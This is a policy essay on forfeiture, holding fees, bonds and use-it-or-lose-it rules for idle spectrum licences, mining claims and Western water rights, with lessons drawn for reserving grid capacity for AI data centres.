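Taking a licence back would also have been risky, as the FCC knew from its long fight with NextWave. In 1996 NextWave, a start-up, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences in an auction reserved for smaller businesses. It paid about a tenth, and the FCC let it pay the rest in instalments. Spectrum prices then fell, NextWave could not raise the money, and in June 1998 it filed for bankruptcy.

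Under their terms, the licences would be cancelled if the holder failed to pay on time. When NextWave missed a payment, the FCC declared its licences void, and in January 2001 it auctioned the same spectrum for nearly $16 billion. But NextWave had gone to court. In *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one, and the FCC did not get to keep the $16 billion.

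The Court decided the case under section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code, which forbids a government agency to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason to insist on payment, since prompt payment helped to show that the right company held a licence. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that the FCC's motive did not matter, because a missed payment had triggered the revocation. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought Congress had wanted to stop agencies from discriminating against bankrupts, not to prevent the government from repossessing, as a private lender could, something it had sold on credit.

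The ruling protects a bankrupt licence holder that fails to pay, but not one that fails to build. Suppose two bankrupt companies hold similar licences. The first has met its coverage requirement but missed a $50 million instalment. The second has paid in full but covers only a fifth of the population when its licence requires a third. Section 525 stops the FCC from cancelling the first licence for the missed payment, but it does not protect the second, because a duty to cover people is not a debt. The FCC could not cancel NextWave's licences for failing to build, because the company's first construction deadline was still years away when it missed its payment.

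If an authority relies on a yearly holding fee and cancels the right for nonpayment, a bankrupt holder may be able to keep the right under section 525. A milestone is a safer condition. The money from a bond is also fairly safe, because the surety owes it and is not bankrupt. Even so, a bankrupt company can contest a forfeiture in court for a long time, during which nobody else can safely build.

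NextWave settled with the FCC in 2004, returning some licences and keeping others. It sold licences to the carrier Cingular for $1.4 billion, and in 2005 Verizon Wireless bought what remained of the company for $3 billion. Its owners and creditors gained when spectrum prices recovered. Most of the public waited until the mid-2000s for service on frequencies that the FCC had first auctioned in 1996.

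### Should the holder sell, or should the government take the right back?

The Rural Wireless Association wanted the FCC to reclaim EchoStar's spectrum and auction it. Liberty Latin America called the sale a windfall. The FCC answered that its rules allow a company to sell these licences before building on them and that EchoStar's were still active, which settles whether the sale was legal but not whether it was a good idea.

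The best argument for a sale is speed, because the buyer is ready, the seller cooperates, and there is no lawsuit. A new auction can take years even when nobody sues. In 2015 Northstar and SNR, two companies through which Dish had bid, declined to pay for 197 licences they had won. In May 2026 the FCC was still describing an auction in that band as upcoming, partly because Congress had let the agency's authority to hold auctions lapse in 2023. With EchoStar close to bankruptcy, an attempt at forfeiture could have led to a long court fight, as it did with NextWave. The FCC would have had a stronger legal case this time, since the dispute was about construction, not missed payments. But EchoStar said it had built, and a court would have had to check that claim area by area.

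However, AT&T's quick start owed more to the temporary authority than to the sale, because AT&T began using the spectrum months before the FCC approved the deal. If the FCC had reclaimed the licences, it could have lent the spectrum to AT&T or anyone else on similar terms while it prepared an auction. A borrower unsure whether it could stay would have invested less, so this approach works best where most of the equipment is already in place, as AT&T's was.

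The main argument against a forced sale is that it does little to deter future holders from missing their deadlines. If the worst outcome is having to sell at the market price, the deadline hardly threatens a speculator, who was planning to sell anyway. Straight Path did have to pay the Treasury a fifth of its proceeds, but EchoStar made no such payment, which would have been $8.6 billion on $43 billion.

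As with a bond, how much a 20% charge on resale deters speculators depends on whether they paid for the right. A speculator who paid the full price at auction can expect a loss if it must give up a fifth of the resale proceeds, but one that got the right free would still keep 80% of them as profit. To discourage speculation in free rights, the charge would have to take nearly all the proceeds.

A private sale also lets the holder choose the buyer, and the highest bidder may be a dominant company paying to keep the spectrum from rivals. To guard against this, the FCC looks more closely at a sale that would give one company about a third of the suitable mobile spectrum in a local market, or 385 MHz. SpaceX would have at most 75 MHz. However, the FCC can only approve the proposed buyer, reject it or attach conditions. In an auction, it could limit how much large carriers buy or offer smaller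 licences that a rural company could afford. But large carriers often win auctions too.

A forced sale depends on the threat of forfeiture. Straight Path probably would not have given up a fifth of its sale price if it had felt sure of keeping its licences, and EchoStar sold while the FCC was investigating it. If regulators always settle, holders will come to expect it, and the threat will weaken.

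The Straight Path decree is the better model for an authority that wants a quick sale but a smaller reward for the holder. It set a deadline for the company to sell, barred insiders from buying and gave the public a share of the proceeds, though that share should have been larger. It did not settle how soon the buyer had to build. This matters because each new holder can argue that its technology needs a new deadline, as EchoStar's sale to SpaceX shows. A buyer that takes over the seller's deadline, or gets only a short extension, will offer less for the right, and most of that discount comes out of the hoarder's profit.

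## What do mining claims show about work requirements, fees and forfeiture?

For more than a century, the holder of a mining claim on US federal land had to do $100 worth of work on it every year. Congress replaced the work with a $100 fee in the early 1990s, and more than half of the remaining claims disappeared within months. The two requirements nominally cost the same, so the change was close to an experiment.

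### A hundred dollars of work

A mining claim is the right to dig for minerals on a piece of federal land, typically about 20 acres. Under the Mining Law of 1872, a prospector who finds gold, copper or another hardrock mineral can stake a claim, mine it and sell the output without paying a royalty. Humphries (2003) notes in *Mining on Federal Lands*, a briefing for Congress, that one person can hold any number of claims and never has to mine them.

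Two conditions were supposed to discourage speculators. The prospector had to discover a valuable deposit, but officials usually asked for proof only when a holder applied to buy the land. The holder also had to do at least $100 worth of drilling, digging or similar work each year and file a sworn statement about it.

In 1872, $100 paid for about 25 days of labour. By 1989 it paid for about one day, according to the General Accounting Office's *The Mining Law of 1872 Needs Revision* (1989). Congress would have had to raise the $100 work requirement to about $2,500 to require the same amount of work. Seriously developing a claim cost several thousand dollars per acre each year.

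The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, examined 100 affidavits from 1987. It took every fiftieth one filed in Arizona and in California with the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which keeps the claim records, until it had 50 from each state. A BLM minerals examiner helped with the review. Much of the work reported had done little to bring the claims closer to development. Holders had maintained fences and boundary markers, picked up litter, put up signs and checked for vandalism.

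The auditors did not try to confirm that the work had happened, and 100 affidavits from two states can't represent the whole country, though officials elsewhere described similar experiences. An earlier review by the same office, in 1974, supports the same conclusion. Of 240 claims, 237 showed no evidence that anyone had ever extracted minerals, and 146 showed no evidence of development work.

Officials could not realistically enforce the work requirement. They received more than 600,000 affidavits a year, covering about 1.2 million claims, and a geological survey, which could count as work, often leaves nothing for an inspector to find. Congress had tried to stop holders from relying on surveys. The U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* let surveys count for at most two years in a row and five years in total, and a survey could not repeat an earlier one. Even if the BLM caught a violation,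 it might have to examine the deposit and defend its decision in court, and the holder could then immediately stake the same ground again.

Near Laughlin, Nevada, the auditors found numerous bulldozer scrapes that the claim holder said were there only to meet the work requirement. This token use was worse than leaving the land alone. Two mining companies said they were holding idle claims in case mineral prices rose. One was mining less than 20% of its claims and the other less than 10%.

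### The same hundred dollars in cash

The General Accounting Office recommended a yearly holding fee instead, and in October 1992 Congress adopted one. Holders had to pay $100 per claim for each of the next two years, with both payments due by August 31, 1993 (Federal Register, 1994). Congress then made the fee a yearly charge.

Myers (1999), in *Testimony of Tom Myers, Ph.D*, gave Congress figures from BLM staff for the months around that deadline. Claims nationwide fell 61%, from 760,000 to 294,000. In Nevada they fell from 258,000 at the end of February to 125,700 on September 1. Myers directed an advocacy group that supported the fee, but Humphries gives almost the same end figure, along with counts for other years.

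| Date | Mining claims on federal land |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1989 | about 1,200,000 |
| Early 1993, before the fee was due | about 760,000 |
| Fiscal year 1993, after the deadline | 294,678 |
| Fiscal year 1997 | 324,651 |
| Fiscal year 2001 | 207,757 |

The fee can't explain the whole fall from 1.2 million claims. About 440,000 were gone before anyone had to pay it, although some holders may have given up early because they knew it was coming. The inflation-adjusted price of gold also fell 40% between 1987 and the end of 1992. In *Mining Claim Activity on Federal Land in the Contiguous United States*, a government data study, Causey and Frank found that holders staked and dropped claims at fairly steady rates from 1979 to 2004, except for a spike in dropped claims that they date to 1992. They thought the cost of keeping large blocks of claims probably contributed to the spike but was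 "not the only factor".

The drop was probably sharper than an ordinary $100 fee would have caused, because the two payments fell due together. The exemption for small holders may also have added to it, since someone with fifteen claims could drop five and pay nothing.

Even so, losing 466,000 claims in about six months is hard to explain without the fee. It also suggests that the old requirement had cost many holders much less than $100. Someone who was really paying for $100 of unwanted work each year would have lost nothing by paying the fee instead. The people with a reason to leave were those who had been doing the work cheaply, or only on paper. (A serious prospector could lose from the change too, because drilling a claim produces useful information and paying a fee doesn't.)

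It is less clear whether anyone else wanted the abandoned land. Causey and Frank divided the country into sections of about a square mile and counted 172,290 in which someone had held a claim since 1976. Only 31,533, or 18%, had an active claim in 2004. Some of the rest may have been closed to mining by then, but many of the dropped claims were probably not keeping anybody out. When a grid connection has a queue behind it, the next applicant can use it, so a fee that released the same share of idle connections would do more good than the mining fee did.

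Holders kept the claims they valued most. Myers called the fee a "mere blip" for large companies and expected it to hurt mainly speculators who staked claims to sell them to real miners. The Congressional Budget Office had considered a much higher fee of $1,000, which it expected to raise about $75 million a year. That implies holders would pay the fee on only about 75,000 claims, so the office must have expected it to eliminate more than nine-tenths of the total.

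The law now requires the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to adjust the fee for inflation at least every five years. The fee rose to $125 in 2004 and $140 in 2009, according to the Federal Register (2024), and the bureau's *BLM announces adjustments to mining location and maintenance fees* gives the latest increase, from $165 to $200 in 2024. These adjustments keep inflation from eroding the fee as it eroded the amount set in 1872, but they started from a figure that had already lost most of its value, and a holder still pays roughly $10 an acre per year.

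In 2023 a federal working group recommended a fee that rises over time for claims with no exploration or production, according to a table published by the Bureau of Indian Affairs. This would put more pressure on holders of valuable idle claims, but an official would again have to decide whether anyone had really explored the claim.

The auditors had also warned that a fee might push holders to buy their land outright. The 1872 law let holders with a proven deposit do this for $2.50 or $5 an acre, after which they no longer had to meet any yearly condition. In 1986 the government sold 17,000 acres this way for $42,500, and weeks later the buyers resold the land to oil companies for $37 million. From fiscal year 1995, Congress blocked new sales one year at a time. Without that block, the fee might have led some speculators to buy land they would otherwise have given up.

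### Ten claims or fewer

Small holders can still do the work instead of paying the fee. The Bureau of Land Management's *Annual Maintenance and Assessment* explains that someone with ten or fewer claims nationwide can apply for a waiver by September 1. The holder must then do $100 of work on each claim and file proof by December 30. Because the government has kept the old work requirement for this group, it still has the difficulty of checking whether the work was done.

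An exemption like this gives companies a reason to split their holdings. A company with 100 claims owes $20,000 a year at the current rate, but if it could put ten claims into each of ten subsidiaries, it would owe nothing. Congress prevented this in *Subtitle B of Title X of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act* (1993) by counting the claims of all related parties together, so the ten subsidiaries would count as one holder with 100 claims. A related party is the holder's spouse or dependent child, or anyone who controls the holder, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A party can have control through shared directors, officers or shareholders, a voting trust, a holding company "or any other means".

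An authority that exempts small data-centre developers from a fee or bond would need a similar rule, since developers often set up a separate company for each site. The rule depends on someone disclosing or discovering the connection between holders. It also makes the fee jump sharply at the limit, because a holder who adds an eleventh claim owes the fee on all eleven, or $2,200.

Congress also based the fee on area, so holders can't pay less by putting more land into one claim. Placer claims, which cover loose deposits such as gravel beds, can be larger than 20 acres, and the holder owes one fee for every 20 acres or part of 20 acres. A 160-acre claim therefore costs eight times as much to keep as a 20-acre one. The equivalent for a grid connection would be a fee per megawatt, because a fee per connection would encourage developers to ask for large ones.

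### One day late

If a holder doesn't pay the fee on time, the claim ends automatically, without a hearing about whether it was idle. The Supreme Court had already considered a similar rule in *United States v. Locke* (1985), which concerned the yearly paperwork for the old work requirement.

Since 1960, the Locke family had made their living from gravel and other building materials on ten claims in Nevada, which brought in more than $1 million in the year before the dispute. They had done the required work but filed their paperwork one day late, on December 31, 1980, when federal law required filing "prior to December 31". They said a BLM employee had told their daughter that this would be in time. The BLM declared all ten claims abandoned, and the Court upheld the decision 6–3.

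The majority reasoned that any deadline is harsh on people who just miss it, and that a court that excused a filing one day late would have no good reason to reject one two days late. Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought Congress had probably meant the end of the year and had drafted the law badly. The Lockes could not stake the land again, because a 1955 law had removed ordinary gravel from the claim system.

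A rule meant to clear away abandoned claims had thus ended ten working ones. But the same rule was also removing more than 125,000 abandoned claims from the BLM's records each year without inspections. The government could have kept most of that benefit and spared the Lockes by sending a warning and allowing a month to reply, because only holders who were still mining would answer.

Congress later gave small miners 60 days after written notice from the BLM to correct a defective waiver application or pay the fee. It gave no such period to holders who simply fail to pay. An authority would be reckless to leave out notice and time to correct a failure when a $1 billion data centre is at stake.

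Officials in Western Australia can fine the holder of a mining right instead of taking the right away. The law firm HFW's *Australian Mining Bulletin* (2025) describes two cases in which holders filed their yearly reports four and five days late and then sold their mining rights. The buyers were liable for the late reports, but each paid only a A$300 fine. Another company paid the rent on two licences about seven weeks late. It blamed a manager's absence, delayed funding from overseas, lost paperwork and a wrong address, and the official hearing the case found its explanations contradictory and dishonest. He decided that the company should lose both licences, partly because it had broken the rules before.

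### Rivals as enforcers

Western Australia still uses a work requirement, which it measures in money. Its *Mining Act 1978* requires the holder of a prospecting licence, exploration licence or mining lease to spend a minimum amount on it each year and report the spending. If the holder spends less than the minimum, anyone can apply during that year or the following eight months to have the licence or lease forfeited.

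A warden, an official who acts as a judge in mining cases, hears the application. The warden can order the forfeiture of a prospecting licence, but can only recommend forfeiture of an exploration licence or mining lease to the minister, who decides. In both cases, the shortfall must be serious enough to justify forfeiture. The alternative is a fine of up to A$10,000, which by itself is too small to deter the holder of a valuable deposit.

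A successful applicant gets 14 days to apply for the land ahead of anyone else. The applicant gets the same priority if the holder tries to avoid losing the case by surrendering the right. If the warden imposes a fine instead of ordering forfeiture, the applicant may receive some or all of it. A holder who forfeits a right for underspending in a case brought by an outsider can't apply to have it restored.

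The state has also dealt with the problem the FCC faced with NextWave. When a court is winding up a company, an outsider can seek forfeiture for underspending without first getting the court's permission, so the insolvent company can't use the winding-up to hold up the case.

Using rivals in this way is attractive given that 600,000 American affidavits went unchecked. A neighbouring miner knows whether anyone has been drilling, wants the land and investigates at its own expense. The FCC got similar help from the anonymous report on Straight Path, although the report's author had no claim to the spectrum.

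Outsiders may bring weak cases in order to be paid to drop them. Suppose a lease is worth A$5 million and an outsider has a 10% chance of winning it. The holder faces an expected loss of A$500,000, plus its legal costs, so it may pay a large sum to end a case that would probably have failed. If the holder is hoarding, a settlement is even worse for the public, because the land stays idle and the outsider shares the profit.

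The Act offers some protection against this. The applicant must pay a fee and meet the time limit, and if it drops the case, the warden can make it pay the holder's costs. HFW adds that when the holder has spent something, the applicant must prove that the shortfall was serious enough for forfeiture. When there is no evidence of spending, the holder must justify keeping the right. This division is sensible because it puts most of the risk on holders who have done nothing.

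Applying the idea to compute rights would be harder. A competitor can see that a site is empty but not how much power an existing building uses, so the authority would have to publish each holder's power use. Large incumbents would also have the most to gain from a rival's forfeiture, and an entrant whose transformers arrived late would be an easy target. The authority could accept evidence from anyone but decide for itself whether to bring and continue a case. It could still pay the informant a reward without having to give a dominant firm its rival's connection.

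Forfeiture can also be slow. HFW's *Missed connections* reports on ten mining leases whose holder had allegedly spent too little in years ending between December 2017 and March 2018. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court was still considering whether money spent on an ore-processing plant counted.

### Exemptions and friendly third parties

A holder can avoid forfeiture by getting an exemption from the spending requirement. The Western Australia Act allows an exemption if the holder needs time to raise money or buy machinery, can't get government approvals, or has a deposit that isn't worth mining yet but may reasonably become so. The first two reasons would cover a data-centre developer waiting for equipment or a permit. The third would cover almost anyone holding a right in case it becomes worth using later.

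The old US rule treated delays more strictly than Western Australia's does. If a neighbour's land or a legal dispute blocked access to a claim, the US government could postpone the yearly work, normally for no more than two years, but the holder then had to do the missed work as well as the current year's. A Western Australian exemption cancels the spending obligation, so the holder saves money by waiting.

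Officials can at least ask whether a holder has tried to solve its problem. MinterEllison's *Five important cases for mining executives from the March 2024 quarter* (2024) describes how Pilbara Gold needed to negotiate with an association over its planned exploration but had sent no proposal and arranged no meeting. The warden found that the company should not get an exemption. The same test would work for developers waiting on late transformers, because those that have ordered them can show a contract and a deposit.

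Companies can also get an exemption by adding up their spending across a group of licences. In a 2017 case, the state's Supreme Court held that this total can include rent, expert reports and other costs connected with exploration, according to Gilbert + Tobin, the law firm which won the case. The rule sensibly lets a company drill where the signs are best instead of spreading its money evenly, but it also lets the company leave one licence idle by spending heavily on another. The court also held that someone seeking forfeiture has no right to be told when the holder asks for an exemption, so outsiders have to watch for these requests themselves.

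The clearest ruling on warehousing involved Regis Resources, which had applied for ten exemptions on this basis. Everyone agreed that its spending across the group was high enough. HFW reports that the objectors alleged Regis had been giving up licences shortly before they expired. A ban on reapplying stopped Regis from taking the same ground again at once, so, they alleged, a friendly third party would apply for it and Regis would later regain control. The warden accepted the allegations and recommended refusing the exemptions.

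Regis argued that the warden should not have considered anything that happened before the company received its current licences. In 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that earlier conduct can show whether a company is willing and able to explore. An official can therefore refuse an exemption because of warehousing even if the company has met the spending test. But the court set aside the warden's decision and ordered a new hearing because she had wrongly required positive proof that Regis was not getting around the law.

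HFW thinks the ruling closes a potential loophole. The ruling is useful because it lets officials judge a holder by a record of transactions, which is much easier to establish than a motive. It also shows how a ban on reapplying can fail. The American related-party test might also miss a friendly third party that cooperates with the company but isn't under its control. A grid operator that takes back a connection would need to find out who is behind the next application and whether that applicant has agreed to sell.

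### Bonds for clean-up

Mining companies post reclamation bonds to cover clean-up. These bonds don't discourage hoarding, but Nevada's experience with them in the 1990s shows what can go wrong with the security behind any bond.

Myers told Congress that by 1999, companies in bankruptcy owned 13 Nevada mines. State and federal agencies held $438 million in clean-up bonds for the state's mines, but about 75% of that was "self-bonding", in which a company backs the obligation with its own finances instead of cash or a surety. Roughly $330 million therefore depended on the mining companies staying solvent. Many of them sold only gold, so a fall in the gold price could close their mines and weaken their guarantees at the same time. An AI company's own promise to pay for an unused grid connection would have the same weakness, because the company would be most likely to abandon the project in a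 downturn that also hurt its finances.

The bonds also didn't cover the cost of keeping an abandoned mine running safely until restoration begins. Nevada set up a $1 million emergency fund for this. When a company seemed close to bankruptcy, the state asked it for extra security to cover up to six months of operation, but by then a surety would have had good reason to refuse to provide it. An authority that may need a larger bond later should arrange for it while the holder can still get one.

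A company can also transfer its responsibility to a weaker one. FMC Gold sold Arimetco two closed mines, along with the duty to clean them up, and Arimetco later went bankrupt. A regulator can guard against this by keeping the seller's bond in force until the buyer has posted an equally good one.

If a bond is too small, the operator may save money by abandoning the mine without cleaning it up. For example, if clean-up costs $30 million and the bond is $10 million, a company with no further liability saves $20 million by forfeiting the bond. Engineers can estimate the cost of clean-up from the mine plan, which is easier than estimating the value of an idle right.

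## Does losing unused water rights prevent hoarding or cause waste?

In the western United States, farmers who stop using a water right can lose it, but this rarely happens. Colorado reviews its water rights every ten years, and its final list of abandoned rights in 2021 included 3,439 of 171,578, or 2%, according to The Water Desk's *Colorado's water users are told "use it or lose it"*. Some farmers still take water they don't need because they fear the rule. Colorado's separate rules for unbuilt reservoirs are the closest parallel to reserved data-centre capacity.

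### First in time

In the eastern states, the right to use a river generally comes with land beside it. Western settlers instead borrowed a rule from miners that whoever first took water from a stream and put it to use had the first claim on it. Eighteen states now use this system, called prior appropriation, alone or mixed with the eastern one (Liguori, 2024, *Colorado at the Crossroads*). In a dry year, a farmer with a right from 1890 can take the full amount before one with a right from 1950 gets anything, even if the 1950 farm is upstream. The older right is called "senior" and the newer one "junior".

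The water belongs to the public. The holder of a water right may take it only for a beneficial use, such as irrigating crops or supplying a town, and the right covers only the water put to that use. Without this condition, early settlers could have claimed whole rivers and charged everyone who came later.

In *Use it or Lose it* (2024), which presents an economic model still in progress, Yoder shows why that would have been profitable. As more people claim water from a river, new rights become less reliable and old ones more valuable. Suppose a unit of water is worth $100 a year, and a new right fails in six years out of ten but an old one in only one. A newcomer would pay up to $50 a year per unit to have an old right instead, so the first settlers have a reason to claim extra water and sell it later. In Yoder's model, the threat of forfeiture does the most good at this early stage. Once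 new rights are too unreliable to be worth much, nobody claims extra water to sell, and a strict rule mainly encourages farmers to overwater their crops.

A holder can lose an unused water right in two ways. Under statutory forfeiture, the right ends after a fixed period of non-use, usually five consecutive years. Koehl's *Partial forfeiture of water rights* says that many states also apply this rule to part of a right, so a holder who uses only some of the water loses the rest. Abandonment requires both non-use and an intention to give up the right. In Colorado, which relies on abandonment, ten years of non-use creates a presumption that the holder intended to give up the right, which the holder can challenge with evidence.

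### Thirty units to spare

Suppose a farmer has a right to divert 100 units of water a year. When she floods her fields, her crops consume 60 units and the other 40 seep back to the river. Then she buys sprinklers and needs to divert only 70 units, and her crops still consume 60.

In a state with partial forfeiture, she could lose the other 30 units after five years. Some states soften this rule. Oregon, for example, changed its law in 1997 to protect some holders who use less than their full amount. In Colorado, she has ten years before the state presumes she has abandoned the units, and she can then answer that she saved the water by buying better equipment. According to Waskom, Rein and colleagues (2016), in *How Diversion and Beneficial Use of Water Affect the Value and Measure*, officials usually accept this answer, but after a long time they may treat the reduction as permanent and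 the 30 units as abandoned.

Critics of use-it-or-lose-it usually say that it gives the farmer a reason to keep diverting 100 units, or not to buy the sprinklers at all. Waskom and colleagues, who included Colorado's state engineer and his deputy, reply that this misreads the law. If she sells her right to a city, the court will let her transfer only what her crops have consumed, which is 60 units whether she diverts 70 or 100. Diverting more than she needs does not enlarge the right. Officials can order her to stop wasting water, and a larger diversion may require her or the buyer to return more water to the river.

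The reply is correct about the sale value of the extra 30 units, but it doesn't cover a farmer who switches to a crop that needs less water. Suppose her crops consume 60 units a year for ten years and 45 a year for the next ten. If the court averages all twenty years, she can sell only 52.5 units. Waskom and colleagues acknowledge that this discourages conservation. Colorado's law therefore protects her less when she switches crops than when she installs sprinklers, even though switching crops is the more useful saving. The 30 units that the sprinklers saved used to flow back to the river anyway, whereas the 15 units from the new crop are extra water for somebody else.

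The reply also depends on officials being able to tell how much water she needs. A local water commissioner may have hundreds of ditches and pumps to visit, and has to estimate the flow where there is no meter. The state uses these records to draw up its abandonment list, and a full ditch on the day of the visit is good evidence that a right is in use. So a lawyer who advises her to divert the full amount is wrong about the law, but following the advice may still keep her off the list.

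### How often holders lose water

Most holders who object to being on Colorado's abandonment list get their rights removed from it. Summit County objected after buying a property whose ditch had carried no water for ten years. It argued that the previous owners had been elderly and physically unable to use the water, and had not meant to give it up. The state agreed, and the county got several more years to start using the ditch.

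Colorado also left rights from before 1929 out of its last two reviews. It shares the Colorado River with other states, and the law is unsettled on how they would divide any cuts. A lawyer for several holders told The Water Desk that every old right Colorado cancels leaves it with less water to defend against its neighbours. The state therefore has its own reason to preserve unused rights, and it exempts the senior rights that a hoarder would most want to own.

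Washington State enforces its rule more often, though mostly against holders who ask to change their rights, for example by moving the water to another field. Yourek, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Does the "Use it or lose it" doctrine have teeth?*, found that the state reduced about 10% of the rights that holders changed from 1967 to 1999, and 35% from 2001 to 2019. The share probably rose because the state hired more staff and the courts demanded stricter reviews. The average reduction ranged from 36% of a right's volume in the central region to 49% in the northwest.

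These figures leave out holders who never asked for a change, and those holders may avoid review. This creates a bad incentive, because someone with unused water risks losing it by trying to transfer it to a person who would use it, but keeps it by doing nothing. A grid operator that checked for unused capacity only when a developer tried to sell a connection would have the same problem.

The Washington figures also weaken the Colorado reply. Many old rights in Washington allow more water than modern irrigation needs, and officials often reduced them to a modern amount when approving a change. The farmer with new sprinklers could well lose her 30 units that way.

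How much water farmers waste because of these rules is unknown, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Cary Denison, a rights holder and former project manager for the conservation group Trout Unlimited, told The Water Desk that some farmers took as much water as they legally could and avoided more efficient equipment for fear of losing their rights. Dick Wolfe, the former state engineer, thinks the misunderstanding has become less common since 2016. Neither estimated the volume wasted. The damage also depends on the river. The excess water eventually seeps back, but later, further downstream, and often warmer and saltier, and some stretches between where it is taken and where it returns run dry.

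Diverting water just to keep the right to it is like the bulldozer scrapes on Nevada mining claims, except that it wastes the resource the rule is meant to make available.

### Rights for reservoirs that don't exist yet

A reservoir takes years to design, finance and build, and few investors would pay for one if someone else could claim the water in the meantime. Colorado therefore grants conditional rights, which hold a place in the order of priority for an unfinished project. Once the water is in use, the right's priority dates back to when the developer first had both an intention to use the water and a visible act to show for it, such as surveying the site. A company that surveys a site in 2026 and finishes its reservoir in 2040 can rank ahead of a farmer who starts irrigating in 2030. A signed grid connection agreement for an empty field reserves capacity in much the same way.

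This certainty for the builder puts later applicants at a disadvantage. The Colorado Supreme Court explained in *Pagosa Area Water and Sanitation District v. Trout Unlimited* (2007) that they may be unable to raise money, because the earlier project could take the water at any time. If they build anyway, they may have to go to court repeatedly to get the earlier right cancelled.

The holder has to show diligence every six years to prevent what the court calls "the hoarding of priorities". A holder that fails to apply for this review loses the right, according to the Yellow Jacket Water Conservancy District. The water court looks for steady progress and considers money spent, permits, engineering studies, construction, contracts with users, and whether the project makes economic sense. This review is more flexible than a satellite milestone because a holder whose permit is late can point to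 other progress. But a project can also keep passing reviews for a very long time.

One such project is the OAR Reservoir in Arapahoe County, near Denver, which has a priority date of June 1984 and a usable capacity of 6,200 acre-feet. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The Colorado Judicial Branch's *January 2025 Resume* (2025) still listed the whole right as conditional, after court findings of diligence in cases from 2008 and 2018. The owners may have worked hard throughout, but anyone with a later claim to the same water has had to plan around the reservoir for four decades.

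### Vidler Tunnel and the missing customers

Colorado's anti-speculation doctrine requires an applicant to have a specific plan to use a specific amount of water, so diligence is not enough if the holder has no use for it. A private company also needs contracts for any water it doesn't intend to use itself. Hobbs (2014) recalls in *Colorado's Anti-Speculation Water Doctrine* that the state's highest court had already warned in 1954 that speculators could use surveys and "token construction" to make genuine users buy them out.

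The leading case began in 1973, when the Vidler Tunnel Water Company started planning a reservoir on the Colorado River and claimed 156,238 acre-feet. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's decision in *Colorado River Water Conservation Dist. v. Vidler Tunnel Water Co* (1979), Vidler had spent about $122,000 on engineers, surveyors, photographers and lawyers, and had applied for a federal permit. It planned to irrigate its own land with about 2,000 acre-feet and had given the city of Golden an option to buy another 2,000. It wanted to sell almost all the rest and had held preliminary talks with Denver and other local governments, but none had signed a contract.

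A milestone rule would probably have favoured Vidler at that stage, since it had made real progress. Its forecast was also reasonable, because a study predicted that the Denver area would need much more water. But the court upheld the right only in part. It said Colorado's constitution guarantees "a right to appropriate, not a right to speculate". It reasoned that if a company could reserve water just to sell it, the people who needed the water would have less reason to develop it themselves, and rich companies could take whatever was left. The legislature wrote a similar test into law the same year.

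The doctrine also hinders useful middlemen. A developer may struggle to sign customers before it has a right, and it can't get the right until it has signed them. *The Anti-Speculation Doctrine's Implications for Water Management* concludes that the doctrine blocks some deals for future use but is worth keeping because it makes the parties say how and when they will use the water. A grid operator could help these developers by granting them a short provisional reservation and extending it only once they have signed a tenant.

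A regulator enforcing such a rule would have to read the contracts. In 2016 a Colorado water district that covered one acre applied to reserve storage for a proposed housing development in another county. It submitted an agreement with the landowners and argued that, as a public body, it was exempt from the usual test. The water court rejected the application, and the Colorado Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020. According to Mealey's (2020), the contract did not show that the district would supply a specific amount of water to specific customers.

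### Pagosa and the next hundred years

The one-acre district wanted an exemption that exists because cities have to plan for future residents. It lets a public supplier reserve water for expected growth without contracts. Turner (2011) writes that courts had "essentially rubber-stamped" such claims until a dispute over the San Juan River, in the state's southwest.

In 2004 two public water districts around Pagosa Springs applied for a conditional right to fill a new reservoir. One of them supplied about 2,900 acre-feet in 2005 to some 9,500 people, nearly all the water customers in the area. The districts' engineer, Steve Harris, had estimated in 2003 that the reservoir would need to hold about 12,000 acre-feet to meet demand in 2040. He then recommended applying for 35,000, the most the site could hold. The water court gave the districts nearly everything they asked for, including the right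 to keep refilling the reservoir until they had stored 64,000 acre-feet in a year, about 22 times what the main supplier was delivering. The districts justified this amount with forecasts up to 2100.

Harris testified that the reason was a kayak course the town was considering, which would tie up much of the river and leave hardly any water "if you don't get in ahead of it". He also worried that a state agency might reserve more water for fish. In the terms used for spectrum and patents, the right had foreclosure value to the districts, because it kept others from claiming the water. Holders seldom admit this, and these were public bodies that may have sincerely believed they were protecting their residents.

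Trout Unlimited appealed. It had cited a National Research Council study that advised against forecasting population more than about thirty years ahead. In 2007 the Supreme Court set aside the decree and sent the case back. The court said a public supplier must prove that its planning period is reasonable, that evidence supports its population forecast, and that it will need the amount claimed on top of its existing supply. It also said courts should look closely at any plan longer than fifty years. The justices repeated a warning from an earlier case that these forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because having the water lets a town grow.

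The water court tried again, and in 2009 the Supreme Court sent the case back a second time. Hobbs (2013), the justice who wrote both opinions, reports that the parties settled in 2011 on 11,000 acre-feet a year and a fifty-year plan. That amount was about a sixth of the 64,000 acre-feet in the original decree and close to the engineer's first estimate. Other public suppliers have run into the same requirement. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Upper Yampa Water Conservancy District v. Dequine Family L.L.C* (2011) concerned a claim that the water court had dismissed because the district had not established a need for the amount.

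A large AI company reserving power for 2035 would resemble Pagosa more than Vidler. It has customers and a record of growth, and its forecast could come true partly because it holds the power. The Colorado courts' most useful answer is what they call a "reality check". The decree caps the total volume, and at each six-year review the supplier must show that its forecasts still hold up, so the court can reduce the right if the expected growth does not happen. But someone has to challenge the original forecast. The Pagosa case took seven years and depended on a fishing charity willing to keep litigating even though it could not claim the water for itself.

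### Investors who keep farming

Colorado has also applied the doctrine to old rights that change hands. The court stopped investors from switching a third of the shares in a canal company from farm to city use because they had not said where the water would go (Hobbs, 2009).

Investors can avoid that problem by leaving the water on the farm until they have a buyer. Water Asset Management, an investment firm, buys farmland with its water rights and leases the land back to farmers while it waits for the water to become more valuable. The tenants grow crops, so the firm fully meets the use requirement. Water Education Colorado's *Liquid Assets* reports that the firm bought $16.6 million of farmland near Grand Junction between 2017 and 2020, and $100 million worth in Arizona in 2024.

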